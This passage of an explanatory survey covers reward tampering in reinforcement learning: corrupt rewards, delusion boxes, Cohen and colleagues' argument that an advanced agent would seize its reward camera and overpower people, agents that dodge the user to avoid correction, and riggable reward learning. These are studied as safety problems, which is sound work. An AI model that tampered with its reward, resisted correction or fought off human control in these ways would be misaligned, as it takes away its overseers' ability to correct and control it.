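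Real agents usually can't collect high rewards by staying in one place, so they have to choose among policies. The policies with the highest rewards might all be different ways of visiting the same corrupt state, so Everitt and colleagues' general version makes sure that the policies it samples from get their rewards from different states. This version also has a guarantee, but it is weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling, and they describe the algorithm as unsuitable for practical use.

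### What happened in the gridworld

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a board of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared quantilising agents with $\varepsilon$-greedy and soft-max versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

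| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Soft-max Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

The Q-learning agent observed a high average reward, about 0.92, in all three settings, but it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents observed similar rewards and earned far more true reward in most settings. Their results varied widely between runs because an agent that picks one tile and stays there either does well or gets nothing.

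The formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for this board, but with one goal tile, that threshold produced a true reward of only 0.049. The formula assumes that high rewards are plentiful, and here nearly every tile was worth 0.1. The low figure is still hard to explain, because only the goal and the corrupt tile showed more than 0.8, and choosing evenly between them would have averaged 0.45. With one goal tile, the threshold made more difference than it should have, and a designer who can't see the true rewards has no obvious way to tune it. *Embedded Agency* raises a similar worry about quantilisation, that increasing optimisation may seem to improve performance until it suddenly fails.

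A similar trade-off appears in language models. A common way to improve a model's answers is to generate $n$ of them and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, when the reward model is flawed, the true quality of the chosen answer eventually falls as $n$ grows. A softer selection rule, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer, reduced the problem when its randomness was tuned well.

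### When the corruption runs out

Another line of research has produced much stronger guarantees. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) studies a setting in which an adversary sets the rewards and transitions however it likes in $C$ episodes, while the rest are uncorrupted. The agent knows neither $C$ nor which episodes are corrupt.

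The algorithm runs several learners in parallel and gives each a different share of the data. The first gets about half the episodes, the next about a quarter, and so on. If 100 episodes are corrupt, the seventh learner gets about one episode in 128, so it receives fewer than one corrupt episode on average. It learns slowly, but corrupt data has little effect on it. The slower learners restrict which actions the faster ones may consider, which lets the agent recover from corrupt data while still learning quickly when the data are good.

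Later work tightened the bound on how much an agent loses because of corrupt episodes. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) obtained a bound that grows with $C^2$ and left open whether it could grow with $C$ alone. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) obtained a bound that grows with $C$, without knowing $C$ in advance, and this matches a known lower limit. The table compares the bounds over a million episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the environment. An agent can lose at most 1 per episode, so a bound of a million or more is useless.

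| Total corruption $C$ | Lykouris and colleagues: $(1+C)\sqrt{T}+C^2$ | *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms*: $\sqrt{T}+C^2$ | Wei and colleagues: $\sqrt{T}+C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,100 | 1,100 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 111,000 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 2,001,000 | 1,001,000 | 2,000 |

These results are compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because they make different assumptions about corruption. Lykouris and colleagues and their successors limit the total amount of corruption over time but let it occur anywhere, whereas Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states but let them mislead the agent forever. A shower that always shows 1 but is worth nothing adds to $C$ in every episode. $C$ then grows as fast as $T$, so a bound of $\sqrt{T}+C$ guarantees nothing, and an algorithm that is robust in this sense can still stay in the shower forever.

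Changing how corruption is counted matters, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) distinguish between counting the largest error among the available actions' rewards in each round and counting only the error in the reward the agent receives. By the second count, a permanently corrupt action adds nothing to the total while the agent avoids it. But if the agent keeps choosing that action, the total grows every round, and the bound grows along with the agent's losses.

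A better algorithm is also unlikely to help. In a linear bandit, each action has $d$ features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) studies a version in which the true rewards can also change from round to round and the adversary sees each action before falsifying its reward. The paper's algorithm has regret that includes a term of order $dC$, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can reduce this term by more than logarithmic factors.

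Permanent errors can be harmless if they are small wherever they could affect the agent's choice. Liu and colleagues study errors proportional to how much worse an action is than the best one, and show that regret then needn't grow in proportion to the error. If the error is always smaller than this difference, a bad action can never look better than the best one. The shower example doesn't meet this condition, because its error is large enough to make the worst choice look like the best.

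An agent can also cope with corruption that never stops, as long as it occurs at random. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), a biased coin flip at each step determines whether the agent sees a genuine reward or one an adversary made up. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) extends the model to false reports about the next state. The total corruption grows without limit, but most rewards from any given state are still genuine, so the agent can compare them and discount the outliers. Comparing rewards doesn't help in the shower, where every visit gives the same false reward.

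Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent can influence how the corruption function changes over time, for instance by building a box around itself that feeds it pleasant observations. An agent that can do this may create new corrupt states as it learns, so its designers can no longer assume that $q$ will stay small.

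## When does an agent gain by tampering with its reward?

An agent gains by tampering when it can alter its reward process and would get more reward that way than by doing the task as intended, allowing for the time and risk involved. A standard agent, which maximises whatever reward it observes, may well have such an opportunity. It is harder to establish that a real agent would notice the opportunity and take it. One argument that advanced agents would do so needs six assumptions, some of which fail for narrow systems such as chess programs.

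### Tracing the routes from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams to look for incentives to tamper. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it maximises (here, its rewards) and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may causally affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. Each time step has its own nodes, so the arrows never form a loop. In an ordinary MDP, for example, the first action affects the next reward by changing the state, $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, and affects later rewards through later states, $A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$.

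An event can be an instrumental goal only if the agent can cause it and it would raise the agent's observed reward. In a diagram, influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward. For example, a gardening robot whose reward depends on how well the plants grow has no reason to try to change the weather if its actions can't affect the weather, and no reason to repaint the shed if the shed doesn't affect the plants.

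The robot may still have a reason to clean its rain gauge. The gauge affects the plants only through the robot's later watering decisions, so the robot's only reason to influence the gauge is to get better information.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. If the diagram is correct and has no path, the influence is impossible. An arrow only means that one thing may depend on another, so the actual dependence could be zero. A path also isn't evidence that the agent aims at reward, which Turner argues agents need not do. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent would need advanced causal reasoning to exploit a path, since it might become good at something without understanding it.

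### Changing the reward function

In the version of rocks and diamonds with changeable settings, the observed reward at time $t$ is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_t$ stands for the current settings. The intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, with the settings the user wants. The agent's actions can change the settings directly or by bringing it to the user, who corrects them. The diagram therefore contains the path

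$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2,$$

which doesn't pass through the rocks and diamonds at all. A tamper-proof reward source has no such path, because every route from an action to the reward goes through the things being judged.

An optimal standard agent changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds are each worth $+1$, then collects both. If it brings two rocks and one diamond to the goal area, it observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is $1 - 2 = -1$.

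Whether an agent gains by tampering also depends on how long tampering takes. Suppose an agent can earn 2 per step for the remaining $n$ steps, or spend $d$ steps tampering, earning nothing, and then earn 3 per step. Tampering gives more total reward only if $3(n-d) > 2n$, or $n > 3d$. If tampering takes ten steps, the agent gains reward when more than 30 steps remain and loses reward when fewer do, although the diagram is the same in both cases. An agent also has nothing to gain if its reward function already gives every state the maximum reward.

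A plain MDP doesn't specify whether flipping a setting is tampering, because the same gridworld could be a puzzle in which the player is meant to find the switch that makes diamonds valuable. If each state includes the values of the settings, the puzzle and the tampering problem have the same states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.

The difference is what the designers intended, which isn't part of the MDP. Everitt and colleagues give a real-world example that also depends on intent. Some people have suggested that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. If this is true, the algorithms are already tampering with their reward process if their intended task is to serve useful content, but not if the company wants only likes.

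### Faking the input

An agent can also leave the reward function alone and change what it receives as input. In the version of the gridworld with an unreliable camera, the observation is $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$, where $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the relevant features of the world appear in the camera's view. The route to a false reward is now

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

The agent gets the most observed reward by filling all four visible cells with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

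The relevant features are those that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are. Comparing the view with the complete state of the world would miss obvious cases, because a camera with a picture taped over its lens still accurately shows the picture, which is part of that state.

The extreme case is the delusion box, which Ring and Orseau described in 2011. A highly capable agent builds the box around itself and its reward function, so it controls all of the reward function's input. An agent that maximises reward can then choose whichever input gives the highest reward. An agent that wanted only to learn about the world would gain little from the box, because it would already know what the box would show.

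A reward-maximising agent may have a reason not to tamper with a camera it shares with the reward function, because it also uses that camera to choose its actions. For example, a cleaning robot that shows the camera pictures of spotless floors can no longer see obstacles such as stairs. In the diagram, the path $O_t \to A_t \to R_{t+1}$ represents this use of the camera, with the observation at one time step guiding an action that affects the reward at the next. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fool that camera and still see through the other, so its incentive to tamper is stronger.

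Seeing also matters less once the agent has little left to do. In the gridworld, an agent with four fake diamonds in view only has to reach the goal area and stay there. Outside a gridworld, the agent may still need to see, because it couldn't otherwise stop somebody who came to dismantle the box.

### A perfect report, read by a camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would find a way to tamper with its reward and use it. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He first assumes away the problem of judging outcomes by imagining a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, on a scale from 0 to 1.

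The agent still has to receive the number that the box displays. Suppose a camera photographs the display, a program reads the digits, and a wire carries the result to the agent as its reward. The box is always correct, but the arrangement isn't an unhackable reward oracle, because the agent can change its reward without changing the world. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this problem because it suggests that a better specification would solve it, whereas any reward has to reach the agent through something physical.

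The agent can use its past rewards to form at least two models of where reward comes from. In the "distal" model, the reward is the number on the box. In the "proximal" model, it is the number the camera records. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models fit the data equally well. Cohen and colleagues call this a fundamental ambiguity in the data about the agent's goal.

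The agent can test the models by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 1. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it drops the distal model. No such experiment can count against the proximal model, because the agent's reward comes through the camera. If the agent then maximises the number the camera records, it has a reason to take and keep control of the camera.

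If the agent were certain of the distal model, it would try to improve the world, because the box measures how good the world is. It might still seek power to make sure things went well.

### Would the agent ask where its reward comes from?

The argument assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person does. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* defends this assumption with the example of an agent treating a depressed patient. The agent could hardly do better than a human therapist unless it was at least as good at working out what was causing the depression and what might help.

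Turner's objection applies here, because an agent that isn't trying to get reward needn't wonder where reward comes from. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must spend its first few attempts at each game working out what raises the score, and then do more of it. Cohen considers this deliberate reward maximisation, and he thinks an agent that learned to do this in games would discover that it works elsewhere too.

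The example shows that some agents must treat reward as evidence about what counts as success, but not that they would prefer reward to success. The argument works even if reward isn't the agent's deepest motive, as long as the agent keeps revising its idea of success to fit the rewards it observes and then acts on that idea. This is a much better description of an agent that keeps learning from rewards in new situations than of one that has finished training and no longer observes rewards.

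In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen also answers the point, which Turner also makes, that people don't aim at reproductive fitness. He says that evolution is slow, selects only on real lives, and hasn't had time to adapt people to changes such as sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate such a change in advance and train the policy for it. He therefore expects better algorithms to be much faster than evolution at discarding policies that miss out on reward.

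Cohen treats goal misgeneralisation in a similar way. If an object that was always on the right moves, as the coin did in CoinRun, the agent should act on the likelier explanation of its past rewards and switch if that explanation turns out to be wrong. An agent that commits to one explanation without testing it will be less capable, so he expects this failure to limit how advanced such agents can be. He accepts that in some experiments on goal misgeneralisation the agent no longer sees its rewards and so can't correct itself.

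### Would it run the test?

Even an agent that considers both models might not test which is right. To conclude that it would, Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, that the distal model doesn't start out far more plausible than the proximal one, and that the agent would lose little reward by testing them.

A rough calculation shows how these assumptions work together. Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives the proximal model, $g$ the extra reward per step it could collect if that model is right, $n$ the number of steps it cares about and $c$ the cost of the test. The test is worthwhile if

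$$p\,g\,n > c.$$

With $g = 0.2$ and $c = 1$, an agent that gives the proximal model a 1 percent probability should test it if the agent cares about more than 500 steps. If the probability is one in a billion, the agent must care about more than five billion steps.

A chess program, for example, has a very small $p$. "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler theory than "I am on Earth, and a computer there rewards me when it records a win". The second theory is also hard to test for an agent that can only move chess pieces. Cohen agrees that the argument fails for such a program. But an agent that works in the wider world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the idea that its reward depends on a camera adds little complexity.

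Designers could try to make $p$ smaller by teaching the agent that covering the camera doesn't count. During training, they might hold a false number in front of the camera and press a button that marks the reward as invalid. But a slightly changed proximal model would still fit this training, with the reward being the number the camera records unless somebody has pressed the button. Cohen thinks enough complications of this kind might lead an agent to ignore the proximal model altogether, and he would like researchers to investigate whether this is reasonable.

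An agent that cares about only its next few rewards has a small $n$, so a test takes up a larger share of the time that matters to it. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave as the argument predicts. He also says he has designed an agent that doesn't plan in the assumed way, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do. These two kinds of agent show that the argument doesn't cover every capable agent.

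### Could it keep control of the reward?

An agent gains little from knowing that a sheet of paper works if people can remove the paper and switch the agent off. The argument therefore relies on the assumption that an agent with a rich enough set of possible actions probably has some way to gain lasting control over its reward, which Cohen takes to mean taking over the world. It also relies on the assumption that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents in a contest it can win. The agent would compete with people for energy, because it would aim to use all the available energy to protect its reward and people would want some of it to grow food.

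The interviewers ask why the agent would go to such lengths when it could seal itself in a room or change a value in its own memory. Cohen replies that an agent that did only this would seriously risk being shut down, so it would have to prevent people from interfering as well. It would also have no natural stopping point. If it could reduce the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, perhaps by building a defence against comets, it would do so, because nothing in its objective penalizes the effort.

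This reply makes limited tampering look unattractive only if people would notice it. An agent that could raise its reward slightly without visible signs wouldn't need to take over anything. An agent that expected to be caught and had no way to resist would do better to keep improving the world. The incentive to tamper therefore depends on how well people supervise the agent as well as on its abilities.

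Another objection is that other advanced agents could act as guards. Cohen answers that the most capable agent could offer the guards a plan that gives them all maximum reward forever, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally matched agents would also do better to cooperate, since the same comet defence would protect both their rewards. He thinks a standoff in which one agent tries to secure a reward and another tries to block it would be unstable, because the first mistake by either side could decide it. But the offer would appeal only to guards that would themselves tamper if they could, and a guard whose goals cover only the next few minutes would gain little from it.

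Writing for The Decoder, Cohen and colleagues conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. This is a much stronger claim than that the agent would have a reason to tamper, and it depends on the assumptions about gaining control and defeating opposition.

In his essay, Cohen estimates how likely the assumptions are to fail in very advanced agents whose builders make no effort to avoid those assumptions. The estimates are his own judgements, and he deliberately sets them on the optimistic side. He allows a 40 percent chance that at least 40 percent of these agents don't plan in the assumed way, a 30 percent chance that testing isn't worthwhile for at least 30 percent of them, and a 25 percent chance that the two models aren't comparably plausible in at least 35 percent of them. But he gives only a 10 percent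 chance that every one of the agents breaks at least one assumption.

### A short proof that tampering wins

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a few lines by assuming much more. The result is part of a proof that no single reward can make an agent reliably accept correction and shutdown in every environment of a certain kind. The agent maximises its total reward, weighting a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. One of its actions, REWIRE, replaces all later rewards with a constant $\bar r$ that is more than twice the largest genuine reward, $R_{\max}$.

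If the agent rewires, its total reward is

$$\bar r\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the agent never rewires its reward, it can get at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is less than half as much as it can get by rewiring. Each step of delay replaces the tampered reward $\bar r$ with a genuine reward less than half as large. The best policy is therefore to rewire at the first opportunity, whatever the agent believes about the state of the world.

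The proof assumes that a reliable, permanent REWIRE action exists and gives a larger reward than any genuine one. For this result, $\bar r$ only has to be larger than $R_{\max}$. The factor of two matters in another part of the proof, where Nayebi adds a state worth $\bar r/2$ that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe. The agent also knows from the start what REWIRE does, whereas the agent in Cohen and colleagues' argument has to learn this by experiment.

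Under weaker assumptions, tampering doesn't always give the agent more reward. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and then yields an average of $\bar r$ per step, but if it fails, people shut the agent down and it gets no further reward. If honest work earns an average of $v$ per step, the agent gains by tampering only if $q\,\bar r > v$. If the reward channel can't carry a number above 1, then $\bar r$ is at most 1. At that maximum, an agent that earns 0.9 per step honestly needs a success rate above 90 percent, while one that earns 0.2 needs a rate above 20 percent. An agent that is worse at its task therefore has more reason to tamper.

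## Can an agent be designed to have no reason to tamper?

In theory, an agent can be designed to have no reason to tamper, but every known design relies on assumptions that real systems may only partly meet. A standard agent gains by tampering because its actions can raise its reward without accomplishing the task. Designers could try to prevent this by isolating or encrypting the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. Their 2021 paper instead collects designs that change what the agent maximises so that it gains nothing by tampering.

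### Scoring the future with today's reward function

An agent that plans has to score the futures it imagines. A standard agent scores each future state with whatever reward function will be in place by then, so a plan to rewrite the function scores well. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, proposed scoring the whole imagined future with the reward function in place now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. For an agent choosing an action at step $k$, the sum to maximise changes from

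$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{to}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

In rocks and diamonds with changeable settings, a standard agent raises its score by making both settings $+1$. A current-RF agent wouldn't raise its score this way, because later settings don't appear in the sum it maximizes and it is too late to change the current settings, $\Theta_k$.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that plays through a text interface. A bug lets the program submit a command that replaces its scoring function with one that always returns 1. If the program scores future games with the function it will have by then, its best plan is to submit the command and stop anyone from undoing it. If it scores them with its current function, it doesn't submit the command, because it predicts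 that its modified self would get the same score whether it won or lost and so would play badly. The designers don't have to penalise self-modification, and the program can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code.

This design needs an agent that can simulate the outcomes of its plans and score them itself. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) adds that the design is easiest to build when the agent knows its own reward function.

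### Whether to foresee a change of goal

A current-RF agent's goal changes whenever its settings do. It may carry rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, carry them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of the agent. A "TI-considering" agent (TI is short for time-inconsistency) plans knowing that its later self will pursue a different goal, while a "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it will always pursue its present one.

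In a simplified example, there are two rocks and one diamond, and the settings start out wrong, with rocks worth $+1$ and diamonds $-1$. The user stands beside the agent's starting point, on the direct route to the rocks. Walking past the user corrects the settings, after which the agent will deliver only the diamond. The agent can collect reward for 20 steps if it walks past the user and for 18 if it takes a detour.

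| Plan | Score if the agent foresees its change of goal | Score if the agent ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Walk past the user | $-1 \times 20 = -20$ | $2 \times 20 = 40$ |
| Take the detour | $2 \times 18 = 36$ | $2 \times 18 = 36$ |

Both agents score their plans with the initial, mistaken settings. The foreseeing agent takes the detour, stays off the setting tiles and gathers rocks. The ignoring agent takes the short route to fetch rocks and meets the user, who corrects its settings. It then gathers diamonds, as the designers intended.

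The foreseeing agent bears out Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that capable agents will try to preserve their goals. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a simulated agent of this kind, which avoids creating successors whose reward functions would make them act materially differently. Such an agent also has a reason to block physical processes that might corrupt its reward function. This is useful when a memory chip is failing but harmful when the designers are trying to fix a mistake. Everitt, Filan and colleagues list further drawbacks. If the reward function is supposed to change as the agent learns, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since trying uncertain actions usually lowers the score it expects.

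The ignoring agent accepts correction because it leaves changes to its goal out of its plans, but this also means it doesn't avoid changing its goal by accident. In the gridworld, the agent's route happens to pass the user but not the setting tiles. If a setting tile lay on the shortest route to a rock, the same agent would walk over it and flip the setting. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that overlooks how self-modification will affect its later actions gives the same value to a plan whether or not the plan includes a harmful modification, so it may damage itself by accident.

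The choice therefore depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Designers may also make this choice unknowingly when they pick a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, naturally behave like the foreseeing agent. Q-learning, which learns as if the agent will take whichever action looks best, may naturally behave like the ignoring agent.

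### What could still make the agent tamper

For both versions, these conclusions assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if, for example, a trading partner can read the agent's code and will deal only with agents that value honesty. The agent then has a reason to rewrite its reward function to win the partner's cooperation, even if it judges the results by the old one.

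The reward function must also be state-based, so that the score for a future state depends on the state itself and not on which reward function is in place at the time. If the current function rewarded having the latest update, the agent would have a reason to install or forge one. If it penalized any change, the agent would have a reason to resist correction.

For the foreseeing agent, the reward function must also be uninformative, meaning it gives no clues about how the world will behave. Otherwise the agent might change a setting just to learn something useful from the user's reaction. The ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption because it plans as though its later selves will never look at the later settings.

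If all three assumptions hold, a foreseeing agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. The first two assumptions are enough to ensure that an ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function at all. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions may not fully hold in many settings, and suggest judging case by case how badly they fail.

### Rigging what you learn

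A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but doesn't prepare for them. Even if it has good evidence that the user will ask for diamonds tomorrow, it works only on rocks today. An agent that treats the reward function as unknown and tries to learn it can plan for several possibilities at once. But if the agent's actions affect what it learns, it may steer its learning towards a goal that is easy to achieve.

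*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child adopts whatever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker is easy and gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function $R_B$. Becoming a doctor is harder and gives a reward of 1 under the doctor reward function $R_D$.

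If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child picks its own goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. If the parents always agree, and the child doesn't know which career they favour, the process is uninfluenceable, because the answer reveals a fact about the world that the child can't change. Formally, let $h$ be the history of everything the agent has done and observed, and $\mu$ a possible environment. A learning process is uninfluenceable if there are probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$ such that

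$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The environment alone determines how likely each reward function is to be correct, and the agent's actions only help it work out which environment it is in.

An intermediate case is an unriggable process, in which, from any point on, the agent expects to end up with the same reward function on average, whatever it does. Suppose each parent answers "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, independently of the other. The average is $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't push the result towards banking. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the answer still depends on whom the child asks, so it doesn't reveal a settled fact about which goal is right.

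### Worse by every standard

An agent with a riggable learning process may act in a way that is worse under every reward function it is considering. This could happen in the example of the parents who always give opposite answers if asking the mother reduced the agent's reward by 1, whichever career turned out to be right.

| Action | Reward under $R_B$ | Reward under $R_D$ | Goal the child adopts | Reward that counts |
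|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both reward functions. The child asks the mother anyway, because that earns 9 under the banker reward function, while asking the father earns 1 under the doctor reward function. The child accepts a reward that is certain to be lower under either function in order to be judged by the more generous one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this. Conversely, they prove that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be replaced with others, without changing the structure of the learning, so that the best policy sacrifices reward in this way.

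A riggable agent may also avoid learning. In a gridworld version of the example, the agent can walk to a pile of money or a stethoscope, with or without asking a parent first. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1, and it gives each career a probability of one half until it asks. If it knows that both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them and goes straight to the money, which it values at $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. This plan is worth $-0.1$ under the reward function that either parent would have given it.

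An unriggable process rules out these sacrifices but still allows manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap its reward so that it gets 1 if the other side wins instead. The process is unriggable because white and black are equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, whether or not the agent makes the swap. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and throws the game.

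Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, for every unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process defined on a large enough set of environments has the same expected reward function after every complete history. For the parents who answer independently, this equivalent process assigns the reward function $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ to the world where both would say "banker", and $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ to the world where only the mother would. If the mother says "banker", these two worlds are equally likely, and their reward functions average to $R_B$.

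Equivalence to an uninfluenceable process does not guarantee good behavior. Two processes with the same expected reward function have the same best policies, so the chess agent has an uninfluenceable counterpart that also throws the game. In an uninfluenceable process, the agent has no control over which reward function is right, but the designers must still assign a sensible reward function to each environment.

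### Inferring what the user wants

One way to build an uninfluenceable process is to make the agent maximise the intended reward itself, $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$, which it never observes. It treats what the user says and does as evidence about $\Theta_*$ and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. In rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal and gathers them. If the board also had an untrustworthy source of corrections, the agent would not change its beliefs based on what that source told it.

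The agent can't change $\Theta_*$, but it can affect the evidence about it. Under assumptions like those for current-RF agents, its only reason to do so is to make the evidence more informative. The designers usually welcome this, since they want the agent to learn about its task. But it also gives the agent a reason to interrogate the user by force. An uninfluenceable process stops the agent from choosing which answer it expects to get, but it doesn't limit how or how quickly the agent gets it.

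A wrong model of the user is a more basic danger. Because the agent never observes the intended reward, it can't learn from experience how reliable the user's corrections are, so the designers have to tell it. Suppose the agent starts out 90 percent sure that the user wants rocks, and the user says "diamonds". If the agent assumes the user is right 95 percent of the time, the probability of diamonds rises from 10 to 68 percent. If it assumes 60 percent, the probability rises only to 14 percent, and the agent keeps gathering rocks. The user would have to give the same correction six times to change its mind, and that works only if the agent treats the user's mistakes as independent of each other.

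A common assumption is that the user acts roughly rationally and makes small mistakes more often than large ones. This assumption doesn't describe a user whom the agent has deceived or threatened, so the agent may mistake a forced answer for a sincere one.

Direct learning is also easy to implement wrongly. A programmer might have the agent form its best guess of the intended reward from the evidence so far, then use that guess to score every imagined future. Everitt and colleagues point out that this produces a TI-ignoring agent instead. A direct learner has to work out what it would learn in each future it imagines and score that future using that knowledge, which can take a lot of computation.

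### What the reward would have been

Another way to make learning uninfluenceable is to base it on what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If the function was written an hour ago, the agent can't influence its goal. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the function itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained by then had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write a function, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

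The general version uses a fixed policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, which the designers choose because it has little effect on the user. The agent predicts the settings $\tilde\Theta_t$ that would have resulted from following this policy, and uses them to score the states that its real actions bring about:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t).$$

In rocks and diamonds, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to settings that reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

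The agent needs to predict what the user would have done, and it can learn to do this from experience if people respond to events the same way in the real and the imagined case. It doesn't need a hand-written model of how the user's statements relate to the user's wishes. It still has a reason to seek information, since better predictions help it find out which settings to use.

Such an agent may also ignore good advice. Suppose it scratches the floor while carrying a diamond, and the user adds a penalty for scratches. If the agent had followed the safe policy, it would have stood still, and the user would never have seen a scratch or added the penalty. The agent can therefore disregard the correction, even though the user was right to make it.

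Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the process is almost certainly riggable. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance. Even "asking a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent" that a capable agent can't exploit.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if nobody will replace that process, so it has no reason to stop people from replacing it. If the learning goes wrong, the user can switch to a process that always returns the current reward function, which makes the agent TI-ignoring.

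### Rewarding the whole history

None of these designs prevents an agent from feeding false information to an intact reward function. The current-RF chess program wouldn't replace its scoring function, but Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that it might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports a win.

One remedy is to base the reward on everything the agent has seen and done, not only the latest observation. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is always a history-based reward function that works. It rewards the agent as long as its history matches that policy and stops after any departure. In the version of rocks and diamonds with an unreliable camera, it would reward the agent only if it takes one step up, steps to the right and then stops. Walking to a tile that adds fake diamonds would end the reward, however many diamonds the camera then shows.

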